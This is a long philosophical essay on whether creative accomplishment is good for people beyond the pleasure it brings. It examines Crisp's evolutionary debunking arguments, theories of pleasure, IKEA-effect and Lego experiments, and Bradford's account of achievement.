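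In his entry on wellbeing for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Crisp calls this general strategy the strongest one open to hedonists. They can accept that the experience machine repels us and argue that hedonism itself justifies our being the kind of people who find the machine repellent.

However, the paradox explains only why creators have to want to finish their work in order to be absorbed in it. The hedonist still has to explain why some of them also think the work valuable. To enjoy a game of chess, a player has to want to win while the game lasts, but she needn't believe that checkmate is good in itself. If creating were like this, we would expect novelists who had struggled with their books for years to agree cheerfully that they had done it for fun. Some would, but others would insist that the book was worth writing.

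Crisp can answer that people who believe accomplishment is valuable will pursue it more persistently. That seems right for long projects. A person who writes only for fun may well stop in the second bad month and miss the pleasures that come in the third year. But a belief can be both useful and true. It is useful to believe that our friends are trustworthy, and often they are. A hedonist who claims that the belief in accomplishment's value is merely useful needs to explain how people would have come to hold it even if it were false.

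### Praise for good hunters

Crisp's explanation starts with hunter-gatherers. He supposes that those who brought back more food got a larger share of it, as well as esteem and status. On his account, people learn what to value from the attitudes of those around them, so they came to value accomplishment. Fletcher's *Wrongness, Welfarism and Evolution* (2007) reports that Crisp repeated the argument in *Reasons and the Good* (2006), where he wondered whether valuing accomplishment is a kind of "collective bad faith". Crisp also thought people had an obvious motive to value honesty and genuineness, since doing so protects them from deception.

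Written out in full, with creative work treated as one kind of accomplishment, the argument is:

1. People value creative accomplishment for its own sake.
2. Among our ancestors, those who accomplished more got more food, esteem and status, and children took on the values of the people around them.
3. This history would have led people to value accomplishment for its own sake even if it had no final value.
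4. If people would hold a belief whether or not it was true, the fact that they hold it is little evidence that it is true.
5. So the fact that people value creative accomplishment for its own sake is little evidence that it has final value.
6. No similar argument undermines the belief that pleasure has final value.
7. So the history of our values favours hedonism.

Crisp is more cautious. He says the history casts doubt on the value of accomplishment, but concedes that the history alone is not enough to debunk it.

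His caution is sensible, because the history fits hunting much better than songwriting. It explains why a group would honour people whose work feeds it, and why its members would want to be honoured. It doesn't explain as easily why someone would care about writing a song that she will never play to anyone. A debunker can reply that groups benefit from honouring skill itself, because a skilled hunter will bring back meat again next week, and that people who have learned to prize skill go on prizing it when nobody is watching. This guess is plausible, but Crisp offers no evidence for it.

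The history also raises a problem for Crisp's advice to value novels for themselves. That advice is good for a hedonist only if people who value accomplishment enjoy life more. *Perfectionism and Hedonism* suggests that cultural evolution may have given us values that promote pleasure, even though they are not about pleasure. But the hunters in Crisp's story gain food and rank. A value could spread because it made a group hard-working and well fed, while making its members no happier or even making them anxious about their rank. We would then have inherited a false belief that did not benefit us.

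### Would the argument debunk pleasure too?

Fletcher first asks why the evolutionary origin of a belief should count against it when the belief is about accomplishment but not when it is about arithmetic. Crisp had said only that it is hard to say what makes a debunking argument succeed, and that the answer depends on the kind of argument. Fletcher thinks this is too little guidance, given how often Crisp uses debunking arguments. In the same book, Crisp uses a similar one against the view that people have special reasons to favour their family and friends.

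Fletcher's main objection is that evolution can explain our attitude to pleasure just as well. Early humans who felt pleasure and pain most strongly would have been the most likely to eat, mate, hunt and avoid danger. Individuals and societies that valued pleasure would also have had an advantage. This applies even to intellectual pleasures, since people who enjoyed finding things out would have understood their surroundings better. Replacing "creative accomplishment" with "pleasure" in the argument above, and Crisp's history with Fletcher's, gives the conclusion that valuing pleasure is little evidence that pleasure has final value.

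Crisp notices this problem in *Hedonism Reconsidered* and replies that the value of pleasure seems to depend less on other people's views. Some cultures have cared little for individual achievement, but human beings have always sought pleasure and avoided pain. This reply doesn't help much, because if wanting pleasure was useful to everyone, natural selection would have made everyone want it, whether or not it was good. People everywhere like sweet things, for example, but we don't conclude from this that sweetness has final value.

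In *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure*, Crisp (2016) makes a point about symmetry much like Fletcher's. He argues, against de Lazari-Radek and Singer, that evolutionary debunking threatens egoism and impartial benevolence equally.

In *Hedonic Reasons as Ultimately Justifying and the Relevance of Neuroscience*, Katz gives a better reason for treating pleasure differently. Explaining why we feel pleasure doesn't show that pleasure isn't good, just as explaining why we have eyes doesn't show that we can't see. A debunker has to discredit the judgement that pleasure is good. When people judge that something outside them is good, they may be projecting their own feelings onto it. But when someone with toothache judges that her pain is bad, she is judging the feeling itself, and Katz finds it hard to see how projection could be involved. He also points out that many other vertebrates share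 these feelings, so their value would not be an invention of one culture or even one species.

Katz says he would change his mind and accept that pleasure's value is open to debunking if neuroscientists found that pleasure seems good only because we project our desires or pursuits onto it. He thinks some positive feelings may be like this, but not all of them are.

If Katz is right, pleasure and accomplishment are not on a par, and Fletcher's objection loses some of its force. But the hedonist still has to show that only pleasure is good. Someone with a toothache may learn from it that pain is bad, but she can't learn from it that nothing else is. The hedonist therefore needs a separate argument to rule out other goods, and undermining our evidence for a value doesn't show that the value doesn't exist. Even if Crisp's history is entirely correct, it should leave us unsure whether creative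 accomplishment has final value.

### Desires that pleasure has trained

Silverstein explains the preference through each person's own past. Drawing on the psychology of Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, he says that a desire grows stronger when acting on it makes someone happy and weaker when it makes them unhappy. His example is studying philosophy. He may begin because he enjoys it, but after enough enjoyment he wants to do philosophy for its own sake, and would carry on for a time even if it stopped making him happy. If it kept making him miserable, he would eventually lose the desire.

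Silverstein then adds the paradox of hedonism. People who pursue only their own happiness keep being disappointed, so their desire for it weakens, while their desires for friendship and independence keep making them happy and grow stronger. Happiness thus leads people to want other things more than happiness itself. They also come to want contact with reality, because deception so often ends in suffering. The experience machine is a rare case in which deception would not hurt and pursuing happiness directly would work. People still refuse it because they formed their desires in a world without such machines. Silverstein concludes that it is good that we have these desires, even though our lives would be better for us in the machine.

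The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Silverstein's argument requires psychological hedonism, and that people who turn down a more pleasant life are a counterexample to it. This isn't quite fair, because Silverstein says plainly that people want many things for their own sake. He uses pleasure to explain how those desires arose, without claiming that pleasure is what they aim at. The encyclopedia's stronger objection is that only experiments could show how far pleasure explains the preference. It accepts a weak version of the claim, since the thought of plugging in is distressing, and some people may refuse for the same reason that they put off going to the dentist.

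Silverstein also makes a bolder claim, which is easier to attack. He says that if all our desires point towards happiness, this would be a mysterious coincidence unless happiness were the only thing good for us. But his own account of how desires form explains the pattern. If happiness strengthens whatever desires lead to it, our desires will tend to lead to happiness, whatever is good for us. Similarly, if a dog learned all its tricks for biscuits, its habits point towards biscuits because of how it was trained, and we can't conclude that only biscuits are good for dogs. Silverstein objected to Nozick that we can't infer what is good for people from what they want, and it is no easier to infer it from what made them want it.

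The psychology is also open to doubt. Caring sometimes comes before pleasure, as with Sidgwick's bored man, who started to enjoy his research only after he had begun to care about the result. Katz reports that neuroscientists have found signs that the brain systems often involved in motivation are separate from those more closely tied to pleasure. An addict can crave a drug without enjoying it, as Silverstein's imaginary smokers do, so his own example shows how a desire could arise without pleasure. He says in a footnote that it would be enough for him if happiness were a large part of the explanation. That may be enough to make us trust our intuitions less, but then he cannot also claim that all our desires point towards happiness.

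The explanation also doesn't explain why people think Ruth had the better life. It accounts for our dislike of deception, but Joan wasn't deceived, since she knew where her songs came from. In *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, Crisp likewise separates achievement from contact with reality, since climbing a virtual Kilimanjaro could take the same planning, skill and nerve as climbing the real one. He now calls the experience machine a distraction from the real question of whether anything besides pleasure adds to wellbeing.

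A hedonist can extend Silverstein's story by saying that people enjoyed making things as children and so came to want to make them for their own sake. This version is testable because it predicts that the desire will fade in people who have long since stopped enjoying the work. A poet who had hated writing for thirty years and still thought it worth doing would be hard to explain this way.

### Great works from a long way off

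Crisp's other replies give reasons to doubt that accomplishment could have the value people think it has, but they do not explain why people value it.

One of Crisp's arguments is that achievements seem less valuable when we compare them with greater ones. Writing *War and Peace* looks like a great achievement, but less so beside creating the universe, and Einstein's understanding is slight compared with omniscience. If everyone were as clever as Einstein, physics at his level might not seem so valuable. One could reply that what counts is fulfilling one's own potential, but Crisp then asks why Mozart's achievements were so much greater than those of a mouse that excelled just as much by the standards of mice. He thinks enjoyment raises no such problem, because hedonists make no claim about how it looks from the point of view of the universe.

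People who think accomplishment is good for us need not claim that it matters on a cosmic scale. They claim that writing the song was good for the nurse. If comparison with a god makes her song look small, it also makes the pleasure she took in it look small. And the comparison shows only that other works are greater, which is compatible with hers being good for her.

Crisp's point about Einstein is more troubling, because it suggests that some of what we prize in great work is being better than other people. If everyone could write as well as Tolstoy, there would be no distinction in having written *War and Peace*. But a person who worked out the story and found the words would still have done everything Tolstoy did, and it isn't obvious that this would be worth less to her because her neighbours could do it too.

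### Does it matter who does it?

Crisp next reminds consequentialists that, in ethics, they care about what happens, not who brings it about. He concludes that they should be wary of a theory of wellbeing on which it matters whether the nurse wrote the song herself or it simply appeared.

This reply can persuade only consequentialists, and it should not persuade them much. Consequentialists tell us to bring about whatever is good, but they can disagree about which things are good. One of those things could be that the nurse writes a song, and her friends can help bring that about by looking after her children on Thursdays. Hedonists also have to ask whose pleasure it is, since someone else's enjoyment does not improve the nurse's life, so it is just as fair to ask who writes the song.

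Crisp had already argued in *Utilitarianism and accomplishment* (*Analysis*, 2000) that accomplishment causes trouble for utilitarians. Utilitarians are consequentialists who also accept welfarism, the view that everything good must be good for some being. A utilitarian who finds hedonism too narrow might add accomplishment to the list of things that are good for people and keep the rest of the theory. Crisp thought this would let in a "Trojan Horse". A piece of work is an accomplishment only if it is worthwhile, which depends on values such as beauty, grace, importance and style. Crisp held that these values can't be reduced to anyone's wellbeing, so the utilitarian would have to give up welfarism and eventually consequentialism too.

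A 2001 reply in the same journal denied that Crisp's arguments supported either conclusion. It pointed out that welfarism doesn't tell us which things are good, only that whatever is good must be good for someone. This suggests a way out for the utilitarian, who can say that the song's beauty helps make writing it good for the nurse, while denying that beauty would have any value in a world with nobody in it.

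Crisp's hedonist also needs a distinction of this kind. In *Hedonism Reconsidered*, he advises her to admit that there are aesthetic values, so that she can explain why people enjoy Jane Austen so much more than lemonade. If admitting that beauty is a value endangers a theory, hers is already in danger. The exchange was also only about whether utilitarians can consistently count accomplishment as a value. Someone who isn't a utilitarian could agree with everything Crisp said in 2000 and conclude that utilitarianism is false.

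### Creating without free will

Crisp also argues that accomplishment and autonomy have value only if people have free will. If earlier events determined everything P did, he asks, in what way was she more independent than Q? Libertarians about free will say that some of our choices are free because nothing determined them, and compatibilists say that a choice can be free even if earlier events determined it. Crisp considers both views problematic. Hedonists don't have to defend either, because enjoyment is good whether or not we are free.

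A theory is better off depending on fewer disputed claims, but this advantage is smaller than Crisp suggests. Suppose it was settled before the nurse was born that she would find her last line on a particular day. She still found it by trying other lines, hearing what was wrong with them, and using what she knew about songs, whereas in Q's case a machine played back words that somebody else had chosen. That difference remains even if determinism is true and compatibilism is false. Without free will, the nurse might not deserve praise for her song. Crisp has therefore found a real difficulty if accomplishment is good for people only because they deserve credit for it, but not if it is good for them because they used their own thought and skill.

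### An oyster with different desires

None of these replies shows what would be hard to accept about hedonism once the preference had been explained away. Crisp faces this difficulty in the case where the angel alters the soul's desires so that it would prefer the oyster's life even with full knowledge of both kinds of pleasure. If the soul doubts that an oyster could have such strong desires, the angel explains that this one will really be like a human being who happens to want oyster pleasures very much.

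Crisp says that the hedonist must "bite the bullet" and agree that the oyster's life would be better for this soul. When he first presented *Hedonism Reconsidered* in 2003, he held that the more strongly people want an experience for how it feels, the more they enjoy it, so stronger desires for oyster pleasures would make the oyster's life better. He adds that hedonists don't have to say an oyster's life could be better than Haydn's for people as they are now.

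He gives two reasons why the conclusion still sounds wrong. We may be judging by our own strong preference for a life like Haydn's, or we may be treating creativity and the appreciation of beauty as valuable in themselves. An opponent of hedonism would also give the second reason. It helps the hedonist only if she has already shown that we are mistaken to value creativity in this way, so she again relies on the debunking arguments.

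Crisp later gave up the theory of enjoyment behind this reasoning. In the published version of *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2006), he defends the older view that enjoyment has a special "feeling tone". In his review of Crisp's book *Reasons and the Good*, Heathwood explains this view by comparing enjoyment to colour. Red and blue look different but are both ways of being coloured. Similarly, sunbathing and solving a crossword clue feel different but are both ways of feeling enjoyment. On this view, strengthening a desire does not by itself make an experience more enjoyable, so the angel's offer no longer improves the oyster's life. But the angel could instead make the warm bath feel better without changing the soul's desires.

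Heathwood doubts that Crisp can deal even with the original oyster case, where nobody has altered any desires. He replies that if no quantity of a lesser enjoyment could match a higher one, then one good quotation from Mark Twain is more enjoyable than all the great meals, massages and heroin highs that anyone has ever had. He suspects that a reader who says no amount of lemonade could be as enjoyable as *Pride and Prejudice* really means that it could never be as good or as important to her. If he is right, a hedonist has to accept that a long enough oyster life would be better than Haydn's for a soul with ordinary human desires.

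## Could the pleasure of creating be had without creating anything?

The test with Ruth and Joan assumes that a pill could make Joan as happy with songs from a device as Ruth was with songs she wrote herself. If it couldn't, a hedonist would also have a reason to tell Joan to start writing, since writing could make her happier. Whether a pill could do this depends partly on what pleasure is and partly on how people's minds happen to work.

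### A feeling or an attitude

According to felt-quality theories, an experience is a pleasure because of how it feels. If Ruth's pleasure in her songs was such a feeling, writing caused it, and something else might cause the same feeling. A drug could in principle give her all of that pleasure on an evening when she wrote nothing and knew it.

The standard objection is that pleasures don't have a feeling in common. Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, quotes Fred Feldman's comparison of the warm, drowsy pleasure of sunbathing with the cool pleasure of a beer on a hot day. Similarly, fiddling with a rhyme feels quite unlike hearing friends applaud the song. Shelly Kagan's answer, which Crisp discusses in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, is that pleasantness is like volume. A tinkling bell and a honking horn sound very different, but we can rank both by loudness. Crisp replied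 in 2003 that people can pick out a sound's loudness when they attend to it, but can't pick out any such quality in their pleasures.

Bramble thinks this proves little, because people are bad at observing their own experience. He borrows an example from Daniel Haybron, in which a man has lived with a whining refrigerator for so long that he no longer hears it. When the compressor stops, he notices the silence and realizes that he has a headache. If people can overlook a noise that is making them miserable, they could also overlook something that all their pleasures share.

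According to attitude theories, an experience is a pleasure because of the person's attitude towards it. On Chris Heathwood's version, it is a pleasure if, while she is having it, she wants to be having it for its own sake. Bramble objects that this gets the explanation backwards, since we seem to hate headaches because they hurt.

Heathwood's version does little to show that writing is irreplaceable, because what Joan wants is still an experience. A device could give her the experience of trying out lines, and she could want that experience while having it. A drug could also change only what she wants, making an evening of staring at the wall pleasant by making her want that experience.

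The case is different if the attitude is towards a fact. People are often pleased *that* something is so, and Feldman builds his theory of pleasure on attitudes of this kind. Much of Ruth's pleasure seems to fit his theory, since she was pleased that she had written her songs. Nobody can be pleased that she wrote a song unless she believes that she wrote it. Joan therefore can't have this pleasure, whatever she takes, as long as she remembers where her songs came from. She can be pleased only that they are lovely, or that they are hers. But Ines, whose device also gave her the feeling of having thought of her songs, could be just as pleased as Ruth that she had written them, because the belief doesn't have to be true.

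Buscicchi defends a view that combines elements of both. On this view, pleasure is a feeling that can help make an experience *about* something. The glow Ruth felt when a line came right would then be about that line, and a drug that gave her an equally warm glow about nothing would leave something out. To supply what was missing, a device would have to give her the line too, though she wouldn't have to be the person who wrote it.

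### Mill's higher pleasures

A hedonist might still say that composing gives a better kind of pleasure, which no amount of contentment from a pill could match. Mill thought that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. By his test, one pleasure is higher in quality than another if nearly everyone who knows both well prefers it, even though it brings more discontent, and would not give it up "for any quantity of the other pleasure which their nature is capable of". To apply the test here, we would ask people who had spent one year composing and another on Joan's pill which they would go back to.

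If the composers all went back to composing, bad evenings included, their choice would be hard to interpret. Mill excludes preferences that come from a feeling of moral obligation, but not those that come from thinking that composing is worth doing. A composer who went back for that reason would be judging composing itself, and we might learn nothing from the choice about how pleasant composing is.

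Crisp sets out a well-known dilemma for Mill. If higher pleasures are higher because they are more pleasurable, then they are just larger amounts of pleasure, and a strong enough pill could match them. If they are higher for some other reason, such as being nobler, then something besides pleasure is good for people and Mill has given up hedonism. In earlier work, Crisp suggested on Mill's behalf that nobility might make an experience more pleasant, and so add to its value as intensity and duration do. Even then, he didn't find this entirely satisfactory, because if nobility can add value by making an experience more pleasant, it isn't clear why it can't add value directly. Nor is it clear why an experience couldn't be both noble and unpleasant.

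The same difficulty arises if we replace "noble" with "made by me". If writing the songs herself improved Ruth's life only by making it more enjoyable, a stronger pill would do the same for Joan. If it also improved Ruth's life in some other way, hedonism is false.

Crisp later answered that no amount of lemonade can give what a reader enjoys in Jane Austen. The same is true of composing, since lemonade can't give a composer the pleasure of discovering that a chord she had rejected is the right one after all. But a pleasure can be unlike any other, as the smell of gardenias is, and still be worth no more than the rest.

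### Pleasures that feel new

Bramble gives the hedonist a reason to care about such differences. He holds that purely repeated pleasures, which feel no different from earlier ones, add nothing in themselves to how well a life goes as a whole. They can still be useful, because they relax us or keep us going until something new turns up. He thinks bodily pleasures soon become repetitive, whereas learning algebra feels different from learning to ride a bicycle, and enjoying a Chopin nocturne feels different from enjoying "She Loves You".

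Bramble's main examples are love, learning and the appreciation of art, but making things would fit just as well. Each song involves a different problem, and solving each one feels different. If Joan's pill gave her exactly the same contentment every evening, then on this view it would have done her nearly all the good it could after the first evening.

Bramble accepts that, under this rule, a morning coffee exactly as enjoyable as yesterday's is worth nothing to the drinker apart from its effects. He treats pains the same way in his summary of the theory, so a tenth migraine exactly like the first nine would do no harm in itself, which is very hard to believe. A hedonist could adopt a milder rule, under which repeated pleasures and pains still count, but for less. But then enough evenings on the pill could make up for never having written a song.

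Variety wouldn't make composing irreplaceable anyway, since travel and chess also provide new pleasures, and a chemist could presumably make more than one pill. Bramble comes closer to claiming irreplaceability when he discusses love. He argues that nobody can have the full pleasures of love for long without being loved, because people who are pretending will get too many small things wrong. In *The Truman Show*, a man whose family and friends are all actors is miserable without knowing why, and is drawn at once to the one woman who really cares about him. Bramble suggests that Nozick's machine might fail in the same way, and that this could be why plugging in seems a bad idea.

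A hedonist could try the same argument for composing. The pleasure of finding a line depends on many small events, such as a rhyme that won't come, a slip of the fingers that sounds better than the right note, or a draft that turns out to be worse than the composer remembered. A machine would have to invent all of these and match them to what she was thinking at the time. That seems hard, but less hard than it would be for love, because the events need only come from a song and not from another person. An existing song, with a record of how somebody wrote it, might be enough.

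In any case, the argument is about what machines can do. Bramble concedes that if a machine could supply the full pleasures of love, it would be best to plug in. He also imagines a machine that calculates every experience a person would have if she stayed outside, then gives her exactly those. He thinks she would lose nothing by plugging in. (In a footnote about a similar case, he wonders whether experiences of free choice can be copied this way. That doubt is more serious for composing than for most activities, since composing consists largely of choosing.) So a hedonist can say that nothing we have now replaces the pleasure of composing for someone like Ruth, but not that nothing ever could.

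### What people will pay for their own handiwork

Whether anything we have now replaces that pleasure is a question for psychologists, but the best-known experiments address it only indirectly. In *The IKEA Effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) split 52 students into some who assembled a plain black storage box from a kit and others who inspected one already assembled. Everyone then bid for the box with their own money. The researchers drew a price at random and sold the box at that price to anyone who had bid at least as much, so nobody gained by bidding less than the box was worth to them. Builders bid 78 cents on average and non-builders 48 cents. Builders also liked the box more, rating it 3.8 on a seven-point scale against 2.5 for non-builders, although 3.8 is slightly below the midpoint.

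In a second experiment, people folded origami frogs and cranes and bid an average of 23 cents for their own. Other people bid 5 cents for the same creations and 27 cents for ones folded by experts. A third experiment used small Lego sets. Some of the 118 participants received a finished model, some built one, and some built one and then took it apart. They worked in pairs and bid on both their own set and their partner's.

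| | Average bid for own set | Average bid for partner's set |
|---|---|---|
| **Received it ready-made** | $0.32 | $0.26 |
| **Built it** | $0.84 | $0.42 |
| **Built it, then took it apart** | $0.43 | $0.29 |

The gap between the two bids was statistically significant only for people whose model was still intact. People who had taken theirs apart had done just as much building, and could have rebuilt the dozen or so pieces in moments. If the bids reflected only how much people had enjoyed building, taking the model apart should have made little difference. In a final experiment with 39 students, those who had to stop two steps before the end bid 59 cents for their storage box, while those who finished bid $1.46.

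*The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (2017) supported the original result and attributed it to a feeling of ownership. Pelled's *When labor leads to persuasion* (2023) combined 55 studies with 5,454 participants. In the 45 that measured how much people valued the product, putting in their own work raised that value by an average of 0.57 standard deviations, a moderate effect, though the results varied widely between studies.

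Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood (2018), in *When and how does labour lead to love?*, found the effect in children of five and six, but not in children of three and four. The older children preferred a foam monster they had stuck together to an identical one, even when they knew that theirs would stay on the museum wall, which counts against ownership as the whole explanation. Sticking on ten pieces instead of five made no difference, which counts against effort, although the children were having fun and may not have thought of the extra pieces as work. But the evidence that making the monster mattered is weaker than it looks. Children who had to hand over the monster they had built and received a different one as a reward raised their valuations somewhat less than children who kept their own, but the difference could have been chance.

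All these experiments give more evidence about the product than about the pleasure of making it. Someone can be proud of a bookcase they hated assembling. Norton and colleagues cite a survey in which people rated work among the least pleasurable things they did and also among the most rewarding. Only four of the studies that Pelled combined measured good feelings such as enjoyment or satisfaction. Their average effect was larger, at 0.76 standard deviations, but with so few studies the true figure could plausibly be from 0.40 to 1.12.

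The people who built the boxes, Lego sets and monsters also had no creative decisions to make, because unlike Ruth they were following instructions. In many of the studies in Pelled's analysis, people did design something, such as a T-shirt or a pair of skis, but they may have valued the result more because it suited their taste.

### Models taken apart

In *Man's search for meaning*, Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008) paid 40 male students at Harvard to build Lego figures called Bionicles, each with 40 pieces that fitted together in only one way. A student got $2.00 for the first figure and 11 cents less for each one after that, until the pay reached two cents. He could stop whenever he liked. For half of the students, the finished figures piled up on the desk. For the other half, the experimenter took each figure apart while the student was building the next one, then handed him the same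 pieces again.

Students who could see their figures pile up built 10.6 on average, while those whose figures were taken apart built 7.2. In the first group, students who built their first figure quickly went on to build more, as one would expect, since they were earning more per minute. In the second group, speed made no reliable difference to how many figures students built. Ariely and colleagues suggest that these students might have become too disenchanted to weigh their time against their pay.

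The same researchers asked 104 students at MIT to search sheets of random letters for pairs of the letter *s*, again for falling pay. Students who put their names on the sheets, and watched the experimenter look each one over and file it, completed nine on average. Those whose sheets were immediately shredded completed 6.3, and those whose sheets were put on a pile unread completed 6.8.

The researchers measured how long the students would keep building and for how little money, but didn't report how much they enjoyed it. A hedonist can say that building is less pleasant when a man across the table is taking apart the last thing you built, and that may well be true. The results fit this explanation, but they would fit equally well if the students got no pleasure from either version of the task and wanted to leave something behind.

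Michael Inzlicht and colleagues use "effort paradox" for the general pattern in which people avoid effort yet value some things more because of it. People differ in this. Kiper, Oyserman and Yan (2024), in *I'll take the high road*, asked 537 students about easy and hard ways of reaching the same goal, such as strengthening their stomach muscles with an electrical stimulator or with floor exercises. The more strongly students believed that life's difficulties build character, the more they favoured the hard way. The easy options included surgery, which anyone might want to avoid for other reasons, and the goals weren't creative. Still, the study suggests that Greg Stock's discovery pill would appeal to some scientists much more than to others.

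### Enjoyment from day to day

Diaries give more direct evidence about enjoyment. For *Everyday creative activity as a path to flourishing* (2018), Tamlin Conner, Colin DeYoung and Paul Silvia asked 658 young adults to report their moods and how creative they had been each day for 13 days. The day after being more creative than usual, people felt more energetic and enthusiastic, and felt more strongly that their lives were going well. Feeling good on one day did not predict more creativity on the next, so it's less likely that the link exists simply because cheerful people make more things. Something else could still cause both, such as a free weekend that gives people time to paint and leaves them rested on Monday.

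Over longer periods the connection is less clear. Scott Barry Kaufman's *The Creative Life and Well-Being* (Scientific American, 2015) reports a study by Michael Ceci and V. K. Kumar in which more creative people were not significantly more satisfied with their lives. Creativity was more closely related to the total amount of emotion people felt, good and bad together, than to either kind alone. If so, people who create a lot may feel more pleasure than others but also more pain, and a hedonist would have to subtract the pain from the pleasure.

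Flow is the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for complete absorption in an activity, and many people would call it the chief pleasure of creating. It is hard to measure. Bramble argues that flow is harder to notice than the pleasure of a massage, because the person's mind is on something else. On his view, a pleasure can be very pleasant and still be easy to miss. Crisp raises a related problem for researchers, since asking a person how she feels may interrupt the activity she was enjoying, while asking her afterwards relies on her memory. Reports may therefore understate how much composers enjoy composing. However, a hedonist shouldn't rely on this too heavily, since almost any life could be said to contain enough unnoticed pleasure to fit the hedonist's theory.

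Even if flow is a very great pleasure, people can experience it without composing. Bramble's own examples include meditating, playing tennis and listening to a symphony. If Ruth got flow from her songs, tennis might have given her as much of it. To find out, someone would have to follow people who gave up making things and took up something equally absorbing.

### Wanting and liking

Research on the brain gives a reason to doubt that a composer who works every night for years must enjoy it. Scott Alexander, writing as Yvain in *Are wireheads happy?* (2010), describes experiments at the University of Michigan on rats eating a favourite food. The researchers used lip-licking as a sign that a rat liked its food. When they disabled one set of circuits, the rats ate just as much but stopped licking their lips. When they disabled another set, the rats still seemed to enjoy the food but made little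 effort to get it. Scientists call what the first set produces "liking" and what the second produces "wanting". According to Alexander, wanting depends mainly on dopamine and liking on the brain's own opioids. The two usually go together, but either can occur alone.

Alexander gives the example of a novel he tried to write. He loved every moment of the writing but never got past the second chapter, because he couldn't make himself sit down and start. The opposite case would be a novelist who can't stop writing but gets no pleasure from it. Findings in rats may not apply to novelists, and lip-licking is only a rough sign of pleasure even in a rat. But most people have finished a bag of crisps they had stopped enjoying, so the possibility isn't far-fetched.

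A bid for an origami frog therefore measures wanting rather than enjoyment, and so does the number of Lego figures a student will build for falling pay. In the letter-searching study, almost half of the students whose sheets were checked and filed kept going until the pay had dropped to nothing, and it is hard to believe that they were enjoying themselves. A composer's persistence likewise shows that she wants to compose. To learn whether she likes it, we would have to ask her how it felt, or find a better sign of pleasure than the hours she puts in.

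The distinction between wanting and liking weakens arguments on both sides of the debate over hedonism. A composer's devotion shows that she wants to compose, but it doesn't prove that composing gives her great pleasure. If she doesn't enjoy it, her devotion isn't by itself evidence that composing is good for her in some other way, since smokers also strongly want to smoke.

### If the pill worked

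Suppose this research succeeded completely. Psychologists find that writing songs causes a great deal of pleasure, and chemists make a pill that gives people who stop writing songs just as much pleasure, in all its variety, with no side effects. Hedonists would conclude that songwriters could take the pill, stop writing, and be no worse off. Everyone else would want to know whether the songwriters had lost anything besides pleasure, but the experiments were designed to measure only pleasure.

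Bramble argues that there can't be anything else to lose. Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson had unhappy lives and became famous after they died. Their fame has not made their lives any less unfortunate, so it seems nothing can benefit people once they are dead. But if something could benefit people without affecting their experience, Bramble asks, why should it matter whether they are still alive? He concludes that nothing benefits people unless it affects what their experience is like.

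The argument works fairly well against the view that fame is good for people in itself, because fame can arrive at any time, even after death, but it works less well against the same view about creating. Dickinson had to be alive to write her poems, so someone who thinks writing them was good for her can still agree with Bramble that her fame was not good for her.

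## Is creating good because it is a difficult achievement?

If writing her poems was good for Emily Dickinson apart from any pleasure it gave her, one popular explanation is that writing great poems is an achievement, and that achievements are good because they are hard. We can test this explanation by comparing three imagined novelists. Hannah struggled for ten years and wrote a fine novel. Tom easily wrote one just as good in a single summer. Dora struggled as long and as hard as Hannah, but her novel is bad. They never showed their books to anyone, and all three got the same amount of pleasure from life, so a hedonist would say their lives went equally well.

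### Effort, competence and the will

Gwen Bradford gives the most developed version of this answer in the book *Achievement* (2015), and a short version in *Featured Philosop-her*, a series of online essays. Every achievement has a process and a product. For Hannah, the process was ten years of writing and the product was the novel. But an acorn's growth into an oak also has a process and a product, and it isn't an achievement. Bradford therefore adds that the process must be difficult and must bring about the product competently.

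Under the difficulty condition, climbing Everest is an achievement but riding a helicopter to the top is not. (In *Failure*, a later essay, Bradford concedes that piloting the helicopter would be an achievement, since only one pilot had ever managed it.) An activity is difficult for someone if it takes a lot of effort from that person. Tying shoelaces is easy for most adults, but it can be an achievement for a man with one arm. Difficulty is different from complexity. As von Kriegstein (2016) explains in *Review of Gwen Bradford*, Bradford's examples are a conversation in one's native language, which is complex but easy, and holding a heavy rock overhead for a few minutes, which is simple but hard. Bradford also counts only effort above a certain intensity. Otherwise, a very slight effort that went on long enough could be more difficult than an hour of intense struggle.

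The competence condition requires, roughly, that one have enough justified true beliefs about how one's actions lead to the product. This rules out flukes. Bradford imagines a man who has never played golf and swings while facing the wrong way. A bird catches the ball and drops it into the hole. The man had no idea what he was doing, so his hole-in-one isn't an achievement. Luck can still play a part in an achievement, and Bradford counts the development of penicillin as one.

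So far this says only what an achievement is. It would be strange if difficulty made something good, since people usually try to avoid it. Bradford's explanation comes from perfectionism. Nearly all perfectionists count reason among the human capacities worth exercising. Bradford adds the will, which includes our ability to exert effort. The argument then goes like this:

1. Doing something difficult takes a lot of effort, and exerting effort exercises the will.
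2. Doing something competently exercises reason.
3. Exercising the will and exercising reason are both good in themselves.
4. An achievement exercises both in one process that leads to one product, and this unity adds further value.
5. So every achievement is good in itself.

Philosophers call a whole an organic unity when its value differs from the total value of its parts. Suppose Hannah had spent her mornings holding a rock over her head and her afternoons solving puzzles she found easy. She might have used as much will and reason as she did on the novel, but she would have missed the extra value of using them together.

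Bradford leaves the quality of the novel out of this argument because many great achievements have worthless products. Being on top of a mountain or across a finishing line is not good in itself, yet the first ascent of Everest and Paula Radcliffe's record-breaking marathon were great achievements. Bradford also compares two novelists, Smith and Jones, who write equally good novels, an example Hirji (2018) discusses in *Not Always Worth the Effort*. Smith has the usual frustrations, while Jones loses his wife, his house and his dog and finds the writing agonising. Bradford thinks Jones achieved more, and the quality of the novels can't explain the difference.

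On this account, Hannah achieved much more than Tom, whose novel may not be an achievement for him at all. If Dora was as competent as Hannah, her achievement has the same "essential value", Bradford's term for the value that comes from effort, competence and their unity. A good product can add to an achievement's overall value, so Hannah's achievement can still be more valuable than Dora's if a good novel is a good thing to have made.

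Dora does worse on the revised account in *Failure*. Bradford now holds that the function of practical reason is to attain our ends, so succeeding is worth more than merely trying well. Many ends are also contrastive, meaning we aim to do one thing *rather than* another. If Dora aimed to write a good novel rather than a bad one, she ended up with what she was trying to avoid, which Bradford counts as bad in itself. If a fire had destroyed her desk and notes in the ninth year, she would only have missed the good of succeeding. And if she aimed just to finish the book rather than give up, she succeeded.

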